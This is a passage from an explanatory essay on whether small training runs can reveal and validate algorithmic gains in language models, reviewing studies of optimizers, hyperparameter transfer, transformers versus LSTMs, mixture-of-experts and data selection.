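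Their comparison wasn't perfectly even, though, because they tried the LSTM with one, two and four layers but each rival at only one depth. With a single layer each, the LSTM scored 59.5 and NAS 59.7, a difference well within the noise. On another of their three datasets, the LSTM and the highway network were almost tied. Most of the newer designs' apparent advantage probably came from tuning, and Melis and colleagues describe the three designs as closely matched. They suspect that the highway network gained less from their tuning because its inventors had already tuned it more thoroughly, which is hard to avoid when people spend months developing a method.

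Narang and colleagues asked a similar question about the transformer. They rebuilt more than 40 proposed modifications in one codebase, trained them alongside a 223-million-parameter baseline, and found that most brought no meaningful improvement. Many of those that did help were minor changes, made the model larger or slower, or came from people working in the same codebase. The team asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check the new versions, and all six who replied said the versions were correct, so implementation errors are an unlikely explanation for the lack of improvement.

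But this was a different kind of test, because Narang and colleagues deliberately kept the hyperparameters the same for nearly all the variants. They argued that a useful change should work without delicate tuning, and that if the settings were the problem, they would have suited a few more of the methods by chance. They also tried to improve one method, the Universal Transformer, which applies the same layer repeatedly. After 25 configurations, its loss had fallen from 2.40 to 2.265, but the baseline had reached 2.182 in the same number of steps. Zhao and colleagues also kept a shared recipe in 2026, arguing that tuning each method separately would bring back the uneven effort they wanted to remove.

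Lion's weight decay shows the problem with using a shared recipe, which favours the method it was developed for, usually the old one. A new method's inventors tend to favour their own. Narang et al. and Zhao et al. therefore give good evidence that most modifications don't work as drop-in replacements, but weaker evidence about how those modifications would perform with their own settings.

Wen and colleagues did tune each method separately, which took much more compute. Earlier papers had claimed that new optimizers trained models 1.4 to 2 times faster than AdamW. Many of these papers took AdamW's settings from the recipe for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. When Wen and colleagues changed only the learning rate in that recipe, a model of 100 million parameters trained up to twice as fast. A speedup that large could account for all of a new optimizer's claimed twofold advantage.

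They compared AdamW with ten alternatives. For models of 130, 300 and about 500 million parameters, they changed one setting at a time, kept a new value if it lowered the loss by more than 0.003, and stopped when no change did. To measure each alternative's speed-up, they fitted a curve for AdamW's loss against the amount of training data and calculated how much data AdamW would need to match the alternative's loss. This is close to a compute-equivalent gain, but it ignores any extra calculation in each step.

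No alternative was more than 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW. The fastest, including Muon and Soap, were about 1.3 times as fast on small models and about 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion parameters. In the longest runs at that size, Muon averaged 66.98% on a set of benchmarks and AdamW 67.15%, so Muon's remaining advantage in loss brought no visible benefit on those benchmarks. Wen and colleagues cite earlier work in which a good implementation keeps the extra calculation for optimizers of this type below 10% per step, but an overhead near that limit would cancel most of a 1.1-fold speedup. Of the papers they checked, the one introducing Soap was among the few that had tuned AdamW separately, and its claimed speedup of 1.4 times came closest to their own measurements.

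Tuning can't correct every flaw, however. The inventors of Sophia, another optimizer, had tuned AdamW's learning rate, but their program didn't fully shuffle the training data, which made AdamW's best learning rate much lower. With properly shuffled data, Wen and colleagues found no significant speed-up from Sophia in models below 500 million parameters.

The evidence that the speed-up keeps shrinking is weaker for larger models. At 1.2 billion parameters, Wen and colleagues predicted the best settings from smaller models and checked the prediction with a full search only for AdamW. If the prediction was less accurate for Muon, they would have underestimated Muon. Still, the speed-ups had already begun to shrink among the smaller models, where they tuned everything directly. Their scaling law predicts that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters, but they trained no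 models of that size. The developers of the large model Kimi K2 chose a variant of Muon.

A benchmark by Semenov and colleagues from about the same time also ranked the optimizers differently, placing Mars and AdEMAMix above Muon. Wen and colleagues think this is mostly because the other team used much smaller batches in its most thoroughly tuned experiments. Two careful groups can therefore disagree about the best optimizer because their hardware suits different batch sizes, and anyone relying on a result also has to match its batch size.

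### Making the test cheaper

Researchers can use less compute by searching more efficiently. Melis and colleagues used a program that chose each new trial based on earlier results. It found a good configuration in about 1,500 trials, whereas trying every combination of five values for six settings would take 15,625. (Melis and colleagues say nearly 8,000, apparently because they calculated 6⁵ instead of 5⁶.) Lourie and colleagues saved the model at eight points while training each configuration and finished a short branch from each point. This gave them results for eight amounts of data per configuration. Eight separate runs would have taken about 2.6 times as much compute.

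The larger saving comes from *hyperparameter transfer*, in which researchers tune small models and carry the settings over to large ones. They can rescale the settings by a formula that is supposed to keep the best values constant as a model grows. Or they can measure how the best values change with size and extrapolate, as Wen and colleagues did. In their experiments, only one of Muon's settings, the learning rate, needed adjusting with scale, compared with four of AdamW's. They checked the AdamW predictions with a full search at 1.2 billion parameters, and the predicted settings gave a loss within 0.003 of the best they could find.

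Lourie and colleagues' results help explain why this works. Larger models are less sensitive to their settings, so a slightly wrong prediction does little harm. They also worked out which model sizes a team should tune most carefully to predict a larger model's loss. Suppose the team fits a straight line to the logarithm of the loss at 4, 8, 17 and 34 million parameters, and extends the line to 268 million. Their formula implies that an error at 34 million shifts the prediction by 1.6 times the error's size, while the same error at 8 million shifts it by only a fifth of that size. Equal effort at every size would therefore waste runs. They haven't yet tested a full experiment designed this way.

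Transferred settings can also be wrong. Semenov and colleagues carried their learning rates up from smaller models and, for some optimizers, didn't tune them again. Wen and colleagues searched directly at a similar size and found that the best values were generally about four times higher. Lourie and colleagues couldn't find a formula that fully captured how the effects of hyperparameters change with scale. A new method may also have its own settings that nobody has a rule for yet, so its inventors have to do the small-scale search before they can transfer anything.

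When transfer works, most of the test's compute goes to confirming the result rather than to the search. In the table above, a thorough search for two methods at four small sizes takes 9.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Confirming the result with one run of each method at 7 billion parameters takes 1.2 × 10²² FLOP, so the search adds less than 1%. The total then depends almost entirely on how large a model the engineer insists on seeing. If 1.2 billion parameters is enough, the two confirming runs take 3.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, about a thirty-fourth as much as at 7 billion.

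## Must a gain that grows with scale be found at scale?

The model size the engineer should insist on depends partly on whether the compute-equivalent gain changes with scale. If a method halves the necessary compute at every size, a careful test at one small size is enough to measure the gain, though someone has to test several sizes to learn that it is constant. Other gains are visible in small runs and grow with scale. The hardest case is a crossover, where the old method does better in small runs and the new one does better in large runs. Josephson's argument is strongest for crossovers, because a researcher with little compute might discard an idea that would be very valuable at the frontier.

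### The arithmetic of a growing gain

Even a perfect model can't predict every next word, so a language model's loss has a floor. The part above the floor is the *reducible loss*, and for many methods it falls roughly as a power of training compute C:

old method: reducible loss = A × C^(−a)

new method: reducible loss = B × C^(−b)

Suppose the old method uses C operations and the new one needs C′ to reach the same loss. Setting the two expressions equal gives

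C′ = (B/A)^(1/b) × C^(a/b)

and dividing C by C′ gives the gain:

CEG = (A/B)^(1/b) × C^(1 − a/b)

If a and b are equal, the gain is constant. If b is larger, the gain keeps growing as long as both laws hold. The constant in front determines where the crossover falls. A method that helps from the start may have its crossover at a size smaller than any model people train.

The table assumes a = 0.08, b = 0.12 and a gain of 0.5 when the old method uses 10¹⁷ FLOP. The exponent 1 − a/b is then one third, so the gain doubles with every eightfold increase in compute. The last column compares the methods when both use the compute in the first column.

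| Old method's FLOP | New method's FLOP for the same loss | Gain | New method's reducible loss at equal compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 4.3 × 10¹⁶ | 0.23 | 19% higher |
| 10¹⁷ | 2 × 10¹⁷ | 0.5 | 9% higher |
| 8 × 10¹⁷ | 8 × 10¹⁷ | 1 | equal |
| 10²⁰ | 2 × 10¹⁹ | 5 | 18% lower |
| 10²³ | 2 × 10²¹ | 50 | 37% lower |

A researcher who compares the methods only at 10¹⁷ FLOP will find that the new one needs twice the compute, and will probably drop it. Repeating the comparison at 10¹⁶ FLOP adds only a tenth to the experiment's compute and shows that the disadvantage shrinks as compute grows. Even searching 256 configurations per method at both scales, as thorough a search as Lourie and colleagues needed for accurate predictions, would take about 5.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or 16 hours on one H100 at full speed.

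Two points show the trend but forecast its size poorly. Suppose the researcher knows the old method's law exactly but tunes the new method imperfectly in the larger run, at 10¹⁷ FLOP, so that its reducible loss is 2% too high. Extending the line to 10²³ FLOP then gives a gain of about 19 instead of 50. If the loss is 2% too low, the forecast is about 114. If the larger run uses 10¹⁹ FLOP instead, the same errors give a range of only 37 to 67. That run takes less than three hours on an H100, and the new method is already ahead at that scale, with a gain of 2.3.

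So this example is only moderately hard. With the same exponents but a crossover at 10²³ FLOP, the gain at 10¹⁷ would be 0.01. The trend would still be visible, but few researchers would keep testing a method that needed a hundred times as much compute as the old one. Those who did would have to trust a projection across a millionfold increase in compute before they saw any benefit.

The C in the gain formula is the old method's compute. Some researchers use C for the new method's compute instead, and the gain then grows as C^(b/a − 1). In the example, the gain at 10²³ FLOP is 50 if the old method uses that much compute and about 350 if the new one does.

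### Transformers against LSTMs

Gundlach and colleagues fitted one of these laws to the LSTM and another to the transformer. The switch from LSTMs to transformers was probably the most important change in language models. They trained transformers with up to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with up to about 20 million, and set the loss floor at 1.9. The exponents were 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for a modern transformer. By the formula above, the gain grows as C^0.28, so it nearly doubles with each tenfold increase in compute.

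An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, the easiest target, and 29 times as much to reach a stricter target of 4.4. Extending the two laws to the compute of 2017, when the transformer appeared, gives a gain of about 77 times. These figures come from the current version of the paper. An earlier version had 6.28 and 26 for the two targets, and Forethought's notes, which rely on earlier figures, list the three gains as about 6, 28 and 91.

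The transformer was therefore clearly better even in very small runs. If we extend the fitted laws to smaller amounts of compute, the crossover falls at around 10¹³ FLOP, which an H100 performs in a hundredth of a second. That is far outside the range of the experiments, but it suggests that nobody training a language model would have seen the transformer perform worse.

Sanderson and colleagues nevertheless class the transformer as compute-dependent. They cite a 2021 study of speech models by Droppo and Elibol, which found LSTMs more efficient than transformers at small scale. Gundlach and colleagues cite the same study because it found a steeper scaling law for transformers, so the transformer's advantage may grow with scale in speech as it does in text, but with the crossover at a different scale. But Sanderson and colleagues take their estimate of the transformer's gain, 20 to 50 times,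 from the original 2017 translation experiments. The low end compares a transformer that used 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP with a rival system that used 7.7 × 10¹⁹. The size of the gain is uncertain because the rival was not a tuned baseline. Still, the gain showed up strongly in a transformer run that would take less than an hour on one H100, so finding it didn't require a large run.

Gundlach and colleagues then reconstructed the past decade's efficiency gains by combining their measurements with published estimates for ideas they hadn't tested. Because gains multiply, they divided the credit on a logarithmic scale. Two scale-dependent changes, the switch to the transformer and a new rule for choosing model size, account for 88% of the reconstructed total.

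This reconstruction depends on a very long extrapolation. By the usual approximation, the team's largest transformer used about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, and they put the 2025 frontier at 2 × 10²³, a million times more. When they widened or narrowed the gap between the two exponents by a quarter, holding the loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP to its measured value, the total gain at 2023 compute ranged from 485 to 35,860, around a central estimate of 3,360. The two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain.

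The LSTM may also have been a weak baseline. The team took most of the LSTM's settings from Melis and colleagues, who had trained on much smaller datasets. One was dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. It was harmful with more data, and removing it cut a small LSTM's loss from 6.5 to 5.9. Other inherited settings might do similar harm. For each design, the team searched systematically only for the best learning rate, using trial runs with a twentieth of the usual data. As the previous section explained, short runs can favour the wrong settings.

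Gundlach and colleagues concede that better settings could narrow the gap. If poor tuning wasted the same fraction of the LSTM's compute at every size, fixing it would shrink the gain without changing how fast the gain grows with scale. But the team kept most settings fixed as the LSTM got larger, so the tuning may have worsened with size, which would exaggerate the gain's growth. They tested one likely fault, the single layer, and found that two layers did worse.

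### A gain that shrinks before it grows

The other scale-dependent change was in how compute is divided between model size and training data. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended putting most of any extra compute into a larger model. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that parameters and data should grow in about equal proportion, a rule known as Chinchilla scaling after one of their models. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the gain from the new rule using a published loss formula, without training any models for the purpose.

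Their expression gives a gain of about 2.6 when the old rule uses 10¹⁶ FLOP, 1.0 at 10¹⁹, 3.4 at 10²² and 7 at 10²³. A team that compared the rules at 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸ FLOP and extended a straight line through the results on logarithmic axes would have predicted a gain of about 0.2 at 10²². Extrapolating from two small scales can therefore give the wrong direction as well as the wrong size when the gain doesn't follow a single power law.

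A better formula would have avoided this mistake without a run at 10²² FLOP. The formula that Gundlach and colleagues used has separate terms for parameters and data, and the curve follows from those terms. But researchers had to fit the terms to results from training runs, and small models alone may not have been enough. According to later work that Gundlach and colleagues cite, Kaplan's team got the exponents wrong partly because their models were small. They also left some parameters out of the count and used the same warm-up period at the start of every training run.

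### Multi-query attention and the wrong measure

Sanderson and colleagues tried to observe compute-dependence directly by training scaled-down versions of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, with about 50 million and 110 million parameters, for 50,000 steps each. (Josephson's post describes a single model of about 165 million.) In the revised paper, multi-query attention and sparse attention, in which each token draws on only some of the earlier ones, were the two tested changes that were supposed to be compute-dependent. In the smaller model, their gains were 0.67 and 0.52 respectively, so both made training less efficient. In the larger model, the gains were 0.93 and 0.96, so both changes seem to be approaching the point where they start to make training more efficient.

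The larger model used only about 2.2 times as much compute as the smaller one, which is too small a difference to establish a trend. Between the same two models, the combined gain from three supposedly compute-independent changes fell from 3.5 to 1.8. If that were a trend, another 2.2-fold increase in compute would take the gain below 1, which is implausible for methods that developers use in much larger models.

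The results for the larger model are also inconsistent. By the paper's definition, a method that reaches a lower loss than the baseline within the 50,000 steps must have a gain of at least 1. Sparse attention reached a loss of 3.418 against the baseline's 3.542, yet its listed gain is 0.964. Multi-query attention has the same problem, though the discrepancy is smaller. If the losses are right, sparse attention had passed its crossover by 110 million parameters.

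In the LessWrong discussion of Josephson's post, the commenter who had disputed his claim about discovery also criticised the experiment for judging multi-query attention by its effect on training loss. Multi-query attention, then the only compute-dependent method in the results, is meant to make a finished model more efficient to run, and the team didn't test that.

While generating text, an ordinary transformer stores numbers called keys and values for every earlier token, to avoid recalculating them. It has several attention *heads*, which do the attention calculation in parallel, and each head has its own keys and values. In multi-query attention, all the heads share one set. The memory needed is:

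bytes = 2 × layers × sets of keys and values × numbers per key × tokens × bytes per number

The 2 is there because each token has both a key and a value. For a text of 8,000 tokens, a model with 32 layers, 32 heads, 128 numbers per key and two bytes per number needs a store of about 4.2 gigabytes if each head has its own keys and values, or 0.13 gigabytes if the heads share one set. The chip has to read this store again for every new token, so a smaller store also makes generation faster. Anyone can do this calculation for a model of any size without training it, so the commenter argued that the benefit at large scale was easy to predict from first principles.

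The original experiments also showed the benefit. Sanderson and colleagues quote the 2019 paper, in which multi-query attention cut the time to generate a token from 46 to 3.8 microseconds. Josephson's description of the method as providing "minimal benefit at small scale" therefore seems wrong about speed, whatever people thought of that speed at the time.

Measuring how much quality a model loses when its heads share keys and values requires training runs, because the loss can't be calculated from memory use. In the 2019 experiments, perplexity rose slightly, from 1.424 to 1.439. The loss figures from Sanderson and colleagues are relevant here. If the penalty really shrinks as models grow, small runs at several well-separated sizes could show it. Another participant in the LessWrong discussion thought that small experiments and a simple extrapolation of memory use would have been enough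 to discover the closely related grouped-query attention and to be confident in it.

### Mixture-of-experts: 2, 7 or 20?

Estimates of the gain from mixture-of-experts differ by a factor of ten, and researchers also disagree about whether the gain grows with scale. Neither Gundlach and colleagues nor Sanderson and colleagues tested the method themselves, because it is hard to implement in very small models. All the estimates compare it with a *dense* model, which uses all its parameters for every token.

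Gundlach and colleagues put the gain at 2 or less, based on published comparisons that include image models as well as language models. They treat it as constant but say that gains from designs introduced after the period they studied may grow with scale.

In *Towards Greater Leverage*, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) put the gain at more than sevenfold at 10²² FLOP. The team, from the Chinese company Ant Group, trained over 300 models and first worked out the best settings for mixture-of-experts and dense models separately. At larger scales, mixture-of-experts models needed much bigger batches than dense ones, so using the same settings for both would have put the mixture-of-experts models at a disadvantage. The gain rose as the model used a smaller share of its experts for each token, and it grew as a power of compute.

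They then tested the prediction by training a mixture-of-experts model with 17.5 billion parameters, of which it uses 0.85 billion for each token, and a dense model with 6.1 billion. After the same trillion tokens, the mixture-of-experts model had a slightly lower loss and did slightly better on benchmarks, and it had used about a seventh of the compute. This is good evidence for the prediction, although it comes from a single pair of models, and a trillion tokens may not have been the most efficient amount of data for either.

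The estimate of 20 comes from *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts*, for which Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues (2024) ran over 100 experiments on models with up to 3.7 billion parameters. They varied the size of the experts and found that many small experts usually work better than a few large ones. From their fitted laws, they predict that a mixture-of-experts model trained with 10²⁰ FLOP will match a dense model trained with 20 times as much compute, and that this multiple will exceed 40 beyond 10²⁵ FLOP. The models in the experiments used only about one in 64 of their parameters for each token, so even the largest, with the longest training, would have taken less than 5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The prediction for 10²⁵ FLOP therefore extrapolates to more than 200,000 times the compute of any of the experiments.

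Krajewski and colleagues estimate a gain of 20, while Tian and colleagues estimate a gain of 7 at a hundred times as much compute. Both teams find that the gain grows with compute, so the difference in scale can't explain the gap, and at equal compute they would disagree even more. Different designs probably account for some of the gap, and errors in the fitted laws may account for more. The estimate of 7 has better support, because Tian and colleagues trained both models and compared them. DeepSeekMoE, an older design, matched a dense model with about 40% of the compute, a gain of 2.5, so a gain of 2 may be about right for some earlier designs.

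Krajewski and colleagues also explain why Clark and colleagues had predicted the opposite in 2022, that dense models would overtake mixture-of-experts models as both became larger. Clark and colleagues had trained every model on the same 130 billion tokens, which was too little data for the larger ones. When Krajewski and colleagues increased the data along with model size, the advantage of mixture-of-experts increased. The design of the experiments, rather than their size, again determined the direction of the trend.

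There is still no settled theory of when the gain should grow. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) derives conditions under which adding experts mainly changes the constant in a scaling law rather than the exponent, so the gain would stay about the same at every scale.

### Finding, testing and sizing such ideas

The transformer and multi-query attention both had large benefits at scale that people could see or calculate from small experiments. Tom Davidson argued that researchers could extrapolate from smaller runs, and Josephson comes close to agreeing in his reply, where he writes that mid-scale experiments probably provide enough signal to identify promising compute-dependent ideas "without needing constant frontier runs". The remaining disagreement about discovery is mostly over how large those experiments must be, and a late crossover is the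 best reason to think that some must be very large.

Reinforcement learning for reasoning may be a harder case. Forethought points out that rewarding a model's successes works only if the model already succeeds at a certain rate. If two small models both solve nothing, researchers have no trend to extrapolate. Forethought considers the evidence for scale-dependence suggestive but far from conclusive. Researchers can also start from a capable model that someone else has trained, so the first experiment needn't include the compute for pre-training.

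Forethought also argues that ideas of this kind become easier to find as compute grows. If nobody had invented the transformer by 2026, even a badly built one would have beaten the LSTM by so much that researchers would have noticed without careful tuning. If that is right, an idea can be found at a far larger scale than was needed to find it.

A gain that grows with scale is more demanding to validate than to discover. A lab needs tuned results at several well-separated sizes, and probably one larger comparison to check that the trend continues. By the usual approximation, the final pair of models that Tian and colleagues trained took about 4.2 × 10²² FLOP, about fifteen times the median total in Barnett's catalogue. Most of that went into the dense model, because the old method needs more compute. The larger the gain, the more compute a lab needs for the baseline to confirm it directly.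 But a large gain also leaves more room for error, because an engineer choosing whether to adopt a method doesn't need to know whether it is 7 or 10 times as efficient.

An estimate of an idea's gain needs to state the amount of compute and the method of comparison. Josephson quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as saying that frontier companies often find gains of a factor of about 1.2, sometimes 2 and occasionally 10. Without a stated amount of compute, these numbers could describe the same idea at different times. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates the transformer's gain at a factor of about 7, or 20% of nine years' progress on a logarithmic scale, and warns that this may be too low if the transformer also made it easier to use more compute. That is close to the gain Gundlach and colleagues found in their smallest runs and about a tenth of the gain they calculate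 for 2017.

The choice of comparison can make it look as if invention is continuing when it isn't. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute used for frontier models has grown about 4.2 times a year. If the LSTM's compute in the formula grows at that rate, the transformer's measured gain over the LSTM rises by about 50% a year, even though the transformer hasn't changed. Comparing the same transformer with last year's would show no gain.

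## How reliably do small runs pick the winner at large scale?

Several teams have measured how often small runs correctly predict which idea will work best at large scale. They try the same options on small and large models and compare the two rankings. In most of these studies, the "large" models have about a billion parameters, because the teams have to train every option at full size to learn which is best.

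### Scoring a prediction

In *Efficient Hyperparameter Optimization for LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026), researchers picked five sets of hyperparameters at random and used each to train two language models on school mathematics problems. One model had 0.5 billion parameters and the other 7 billion. The small-model and large-model rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.90 and a Kendall correlation of 0.80. Both measures equal 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. For n options without ties:

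Spearman = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) ÷ (n³ − n)

Kendall = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs

*Decision accuracy* is the percentage of pairs for which the small runs give the right winner. Without ties, it equals (1 + Kendall correlation) ÷ 2, so guessing scores 50% on average. Five options make ten pairs, and a Spearman correlation of 0.90 with a Kendall correlation of 0.80 means that two options next to each other in the ranking swapped places. The table shows two ways this could happen.

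| Option | Rank in small runs | Rank in large runs, case 1 | Rank in large runs, case 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| D | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| E | 5 | 4 | 5 |

Decision accuracy is 90% in both cases, but the small runs rank the best option first only in case 1. A team that trained both A and B at large scale would find the best option in either case. A test with only five options is weak evidence, since a random ranking would reach at least 90% accuracy one time in 24.

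### Choosing training data

The most thorough tests concern the choice of training text. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, on each of 25 corpora. They judged the billion-parameter models by average accuracy on ten multiple-choice benchmarks. The ranking at 150 million parameters correctly predicted the winner at a billion for about 80% of the 300 pairs of corpora. All the models were trained on 100 tokens per parameter, so a run at 150 million parameters took about 2% of the compute of a run at a billion.

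Noise probably causes some of the errors. For some corpora, full-size runs that differed only in their seeds had scores with a standard deviation of up to two percentage points on most benchmarks. Magnusson and colleagues therefore averaged three runs to decide which corpus had won.

Magnusson and colleagues also tried eight ways of fitting scaling laws to several small sizes, and none led to better decisions than ranking the corpora at one size with the same compute. A ranking at one size can't predict a crossover, so its success suggests that crossovers between these corpora are fairly rare. But they also saw the trends cross frequently, and found it hard to tell real crossovers from noise.

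A lab that has chosen a corpus will tune the training settings to suit it, so it wants the corpus that does best after tuning, rather than the one that does best when every corpus gets the same settings. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested whether small runs can identify that corpus, using more than 20,000 training runs. They compared 23 corpora and tuned the larger models, which had up to a billion parameters, separately for each one. When they trained the small models with standard learning rates, the Spearman correlation between the small-model and large-model rankings was below 0.75. With learning rates under 10⁻⁴, it rose above 0.92 for all three small models.

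If the scores at both scales follow roughly bell-shaped distributions, a Spearman correlation of 0.75 corresponds to a decision accuracy of about 78%, and 0.92 to about 88%. The disappointing result with standard learning rates is therefore close to the 80% that Magnusson and colleagues reported as a success, although they ranked corpora by benchmark accuracy and Wang and colleagues mainly by loss. For many individual kinds of text, however, the correlation at standard learning rates was near zero or negative. A team that used small runs at these rates to choose a few corpora for full-scale testing could end up with a loss more than 0.25 above the best available.

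Wang and colleagues use a simplified calculation to explain how the learning rate can change the winner. For one training step with learning rate η:

change in loss ≈ −ηa + ½η²b

Here a measures how well the direction of the step suits the test text, and b measures how quickly the benefit shrinks as the step gets longer. Suppose corpus A has a = 1.0 and b = 4, while corpus B has a = 0.9 and b = 2. A lowers the loss more at η = 0.01 (0.0098 against 0.0089), but B lowers it more at η = 0.2 (0.14 against 0.12). In the real experiments, slightly increasing the learning rate was enough to reverse the ranking of a widely used web corpus and a version of it with more of the duplicate text removed.

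With a very small learning rate, b hardly matters and the ranking depends mostly on a. The small models probably end up worse than they could have been, but they are needed only for the ranking. Wang and colleagues prove that the ranking carries over for a much simpler kind of model. For language models, the evidence is experimental and covers only models of up to a billion parameters.

Tiny models can help developers decide how to mix text sources. *Data Mixing as Mixture Experiment* (2026) fitted a formula to the results of 512 mixtures, each tried on a model with a million parameters. The simplest version of the formula predicted most of the ranking of other mixtures at 60 million and a billion parameters. The result at a billion is less certain because it covers only 64 mixtures.

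Wang and colleagues studied only training in which the model sees each text once. When good text is scarce, developers repeat it, and the best number of repetitions can change over a small range of model sizes. In *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining*, Wang and Kanamori (2026) repeated a pool of 100 million tokens that always made up 80% of the training data, with other text making up the rest. With text from Wikipedia, 36 passes over the pool gave a lower loss than 24 at 35 million parameters, but a higher loss at 80 million.

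On Proof-Pile-2, a collection of mathematical text, training for 16 passes over the data worked better than 8 at 50 million parameters but worse at 80 million. At 520 million, the loss was about 0.5 higher after 16 passes than after 8, and 8 passes won all twelve paired comparisons. A gap of 0.5 means that the 8-pass model typically gave the correct next token about 1.6 times as much probability. A developer who relied on the 50-million-parameter result would therefore have used twice as much compute to train a much worse model.

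Small runs were still useful when Wang and Kanamori extrapolated the trend across model sizes. For two other corpora, one of medical papers and one of court decisions, they measured how the disadvantage of each repetition count changed between 35 million and 80 million parameters. They extended those trends to 520 million parameters and shortlisted the three most promising of seven counts for each corpus. Both shortlists included the best count, which was not among the top three at 80 million for either corpus. Wang and Kanamori estimate that this procedure, including the small runs, would take 65.6% less compute than testing all seven counts at 520 million.

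Three counts picked at random would include the best one for both corpora about 18% of the time, so two successes are only modest evidence. Both shortlists also held up in a later test at 200 million parameters. Trends probably helped here because the best repetition count changed steadily with model size. They didn't help in Magnusson and colleagues' experiments, probably because many of the differences between corpora were small compared with the noise.

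### Choosing training settings

Training settings can transfer well, but one that works on a small model may be too aggressive for a large one. In the example with five sets of hyperparameters, learning rates above 5 × 10⁻⁶ could look good on the 0.5-billion-parameter model but cause the 7-billion-parameter model to overfit, or learn its training examples too closely.

Small runs often exaggerate the gain from a new optimizer, as Wen and colleagues found for the alternatives to AdamW. In other cases the gain disappears. In *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Semenov and colleagues, 2025), optimizers such as Lion, which use only the sign of each proposed adjustment, could beat AdamW on smaller models when batches were large enough, but the advantage didn't last as the models grew.

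Some choices even changed from harmful to helpful in an experiment with an automated researcher. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, Safdar and Saadeldin (2026) had a language-model agent design an image classifier through about a hundred experiments, each changing one thing. The agent began with CIFAR-10, a set of small images in 10 classes, and later moved to CIFAR-100, which has 100, and to a larger classifier. The table shows how three choices affected accuracy, in percentage points.

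| Choice | CIFAR-10, 5.8 million parameters | CIFAR-100, 22 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Add mixup (train on blends of two images) | −0.68 | +0.77 |
| Add label smoothing (make the target labels less certain) | −0.13 | +0.30 |
| Remove drop-path (stop skipping parts of the network at random) | +0.46 | −0.60 |

These reversals don't isolate the effect of scale, because the dataset and the model changed together. Safdar and Saadeldin attribute the mixup and label-smoothing reversals to the larger number of classes, and only the drop-path reversal to the size of the model. The results come from a single research run, and the agent never proposed repeating experiments with several seeds, so the smallest effects may be noise. But the agent carried its old settings over to the new task without checking them, and began to retest them only after a human told it to. An automated lab that ran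 thousands of small experiments could build up many unchecked settings.

### Choosing an architecture

There is less evidence on architectures. *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (Tay, Dehghani and colleagues, 2022) compared ten designs and found that the best one could change with scale. Lourie and colleagues examined a single choice, where to put the transformer's normalization layers, in much more detail. The original transformer had them after each main calculation (post-norm), but developers now usually put them before it (pre-norm). Lourie and colleagues say the field took nearly three years to settle the question.

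Lourie and colleagues tried 511 configurations of post-norm at 4 million parameters, 512 at 34 million and 128 at 134 million. For pre-norm, they tried 128 at each size. Together, these runs used as much compute as about 4.6 runs with a billion parameters, and the runs at 134 million accounted for 86% of it. They fitted scaling laws to the results at 4 million and 34 million and checked them at 134 million.

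They also checked whether the comparison might be misleading. The searches seemed to come close to the best settings for both designs, although post-norm was harder to tune. As the models grew, good configurations became much more common for pre-norm but only slightly more common for post-norm. At equal loss, the two designs also had similar benchmark scores.

Even so, the scaling laws didn't settle which design wins at large scale. The fitted laws imply that post-norm eventually wins, at sizes beyond those tested, if each design has its own loss floor, but that pre-norm stays ahead if they share one. Small models are too far above the floor to show which assumption is right. When Lourie and colleagues fitted the same kind of law to independent samples of 128 runs at each of four sizes, their estimates of the floor varied widely.

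They chose pre-norm because it scaled better within the tested range and was easier to tune. The choice was sensible, but they already knew which answer the field had reached, so the result is weaker evidence than a correct prediction about an open question. Their method also applies only to changes in the model, and they warn that loss becomes a poor guide to a model's abilities when the training data changes.

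### Predicting skills that small models lack

Small runs are much less informative about skills that small models don't have, so the compute needed for a prediction depends heavily on the benchmark. Magnusson and colleagues could make useful predictions for ARC Easy, a set of simple science questions, with 100,000 times less compute than the full-size runs. They did better than guessing on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, only when they used partly trained versions of the full-size, billion-parameter models. Lourie and colleagues cite earlier research in which as few as 39% of tasks scaled reliably.

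Small runs can pick the better training corpus more reliably when corpora are ranked by the probability the model gives to correct answers instead of by the number of problems it solves. A small model may fail almost every programming problem but still give the correct program a higher probability if it was trained on a better corpus. When Magnusson and colleagues switched to this kind of measure, decision accuracy on two programming benchmarks rose from near chance to about 80%. On several benchmarks, it exceeded 80% with runs that used only 0.01% of the compute of the full-size runs, which is about 7 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per run, or 70 seconds on one H100 at full speed. On two mathematics benchmarks, however, decision accuracy stayed near chance.

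In mathematics, a small model's score can even move in the opposite direction from those of larger models. *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model* (Koh, Suk and colleagues, 2025) tracked results on MATH500, a set of competition problems, as models trained on more text. Larger models improved steadily, but the scores of a billion-parameter model were noisy and drifted downward. Koh and colleagues instead measured how well the small model predicted a worked solution written by a much more capable model, giving more weight to the words about which the capable model was most confident.

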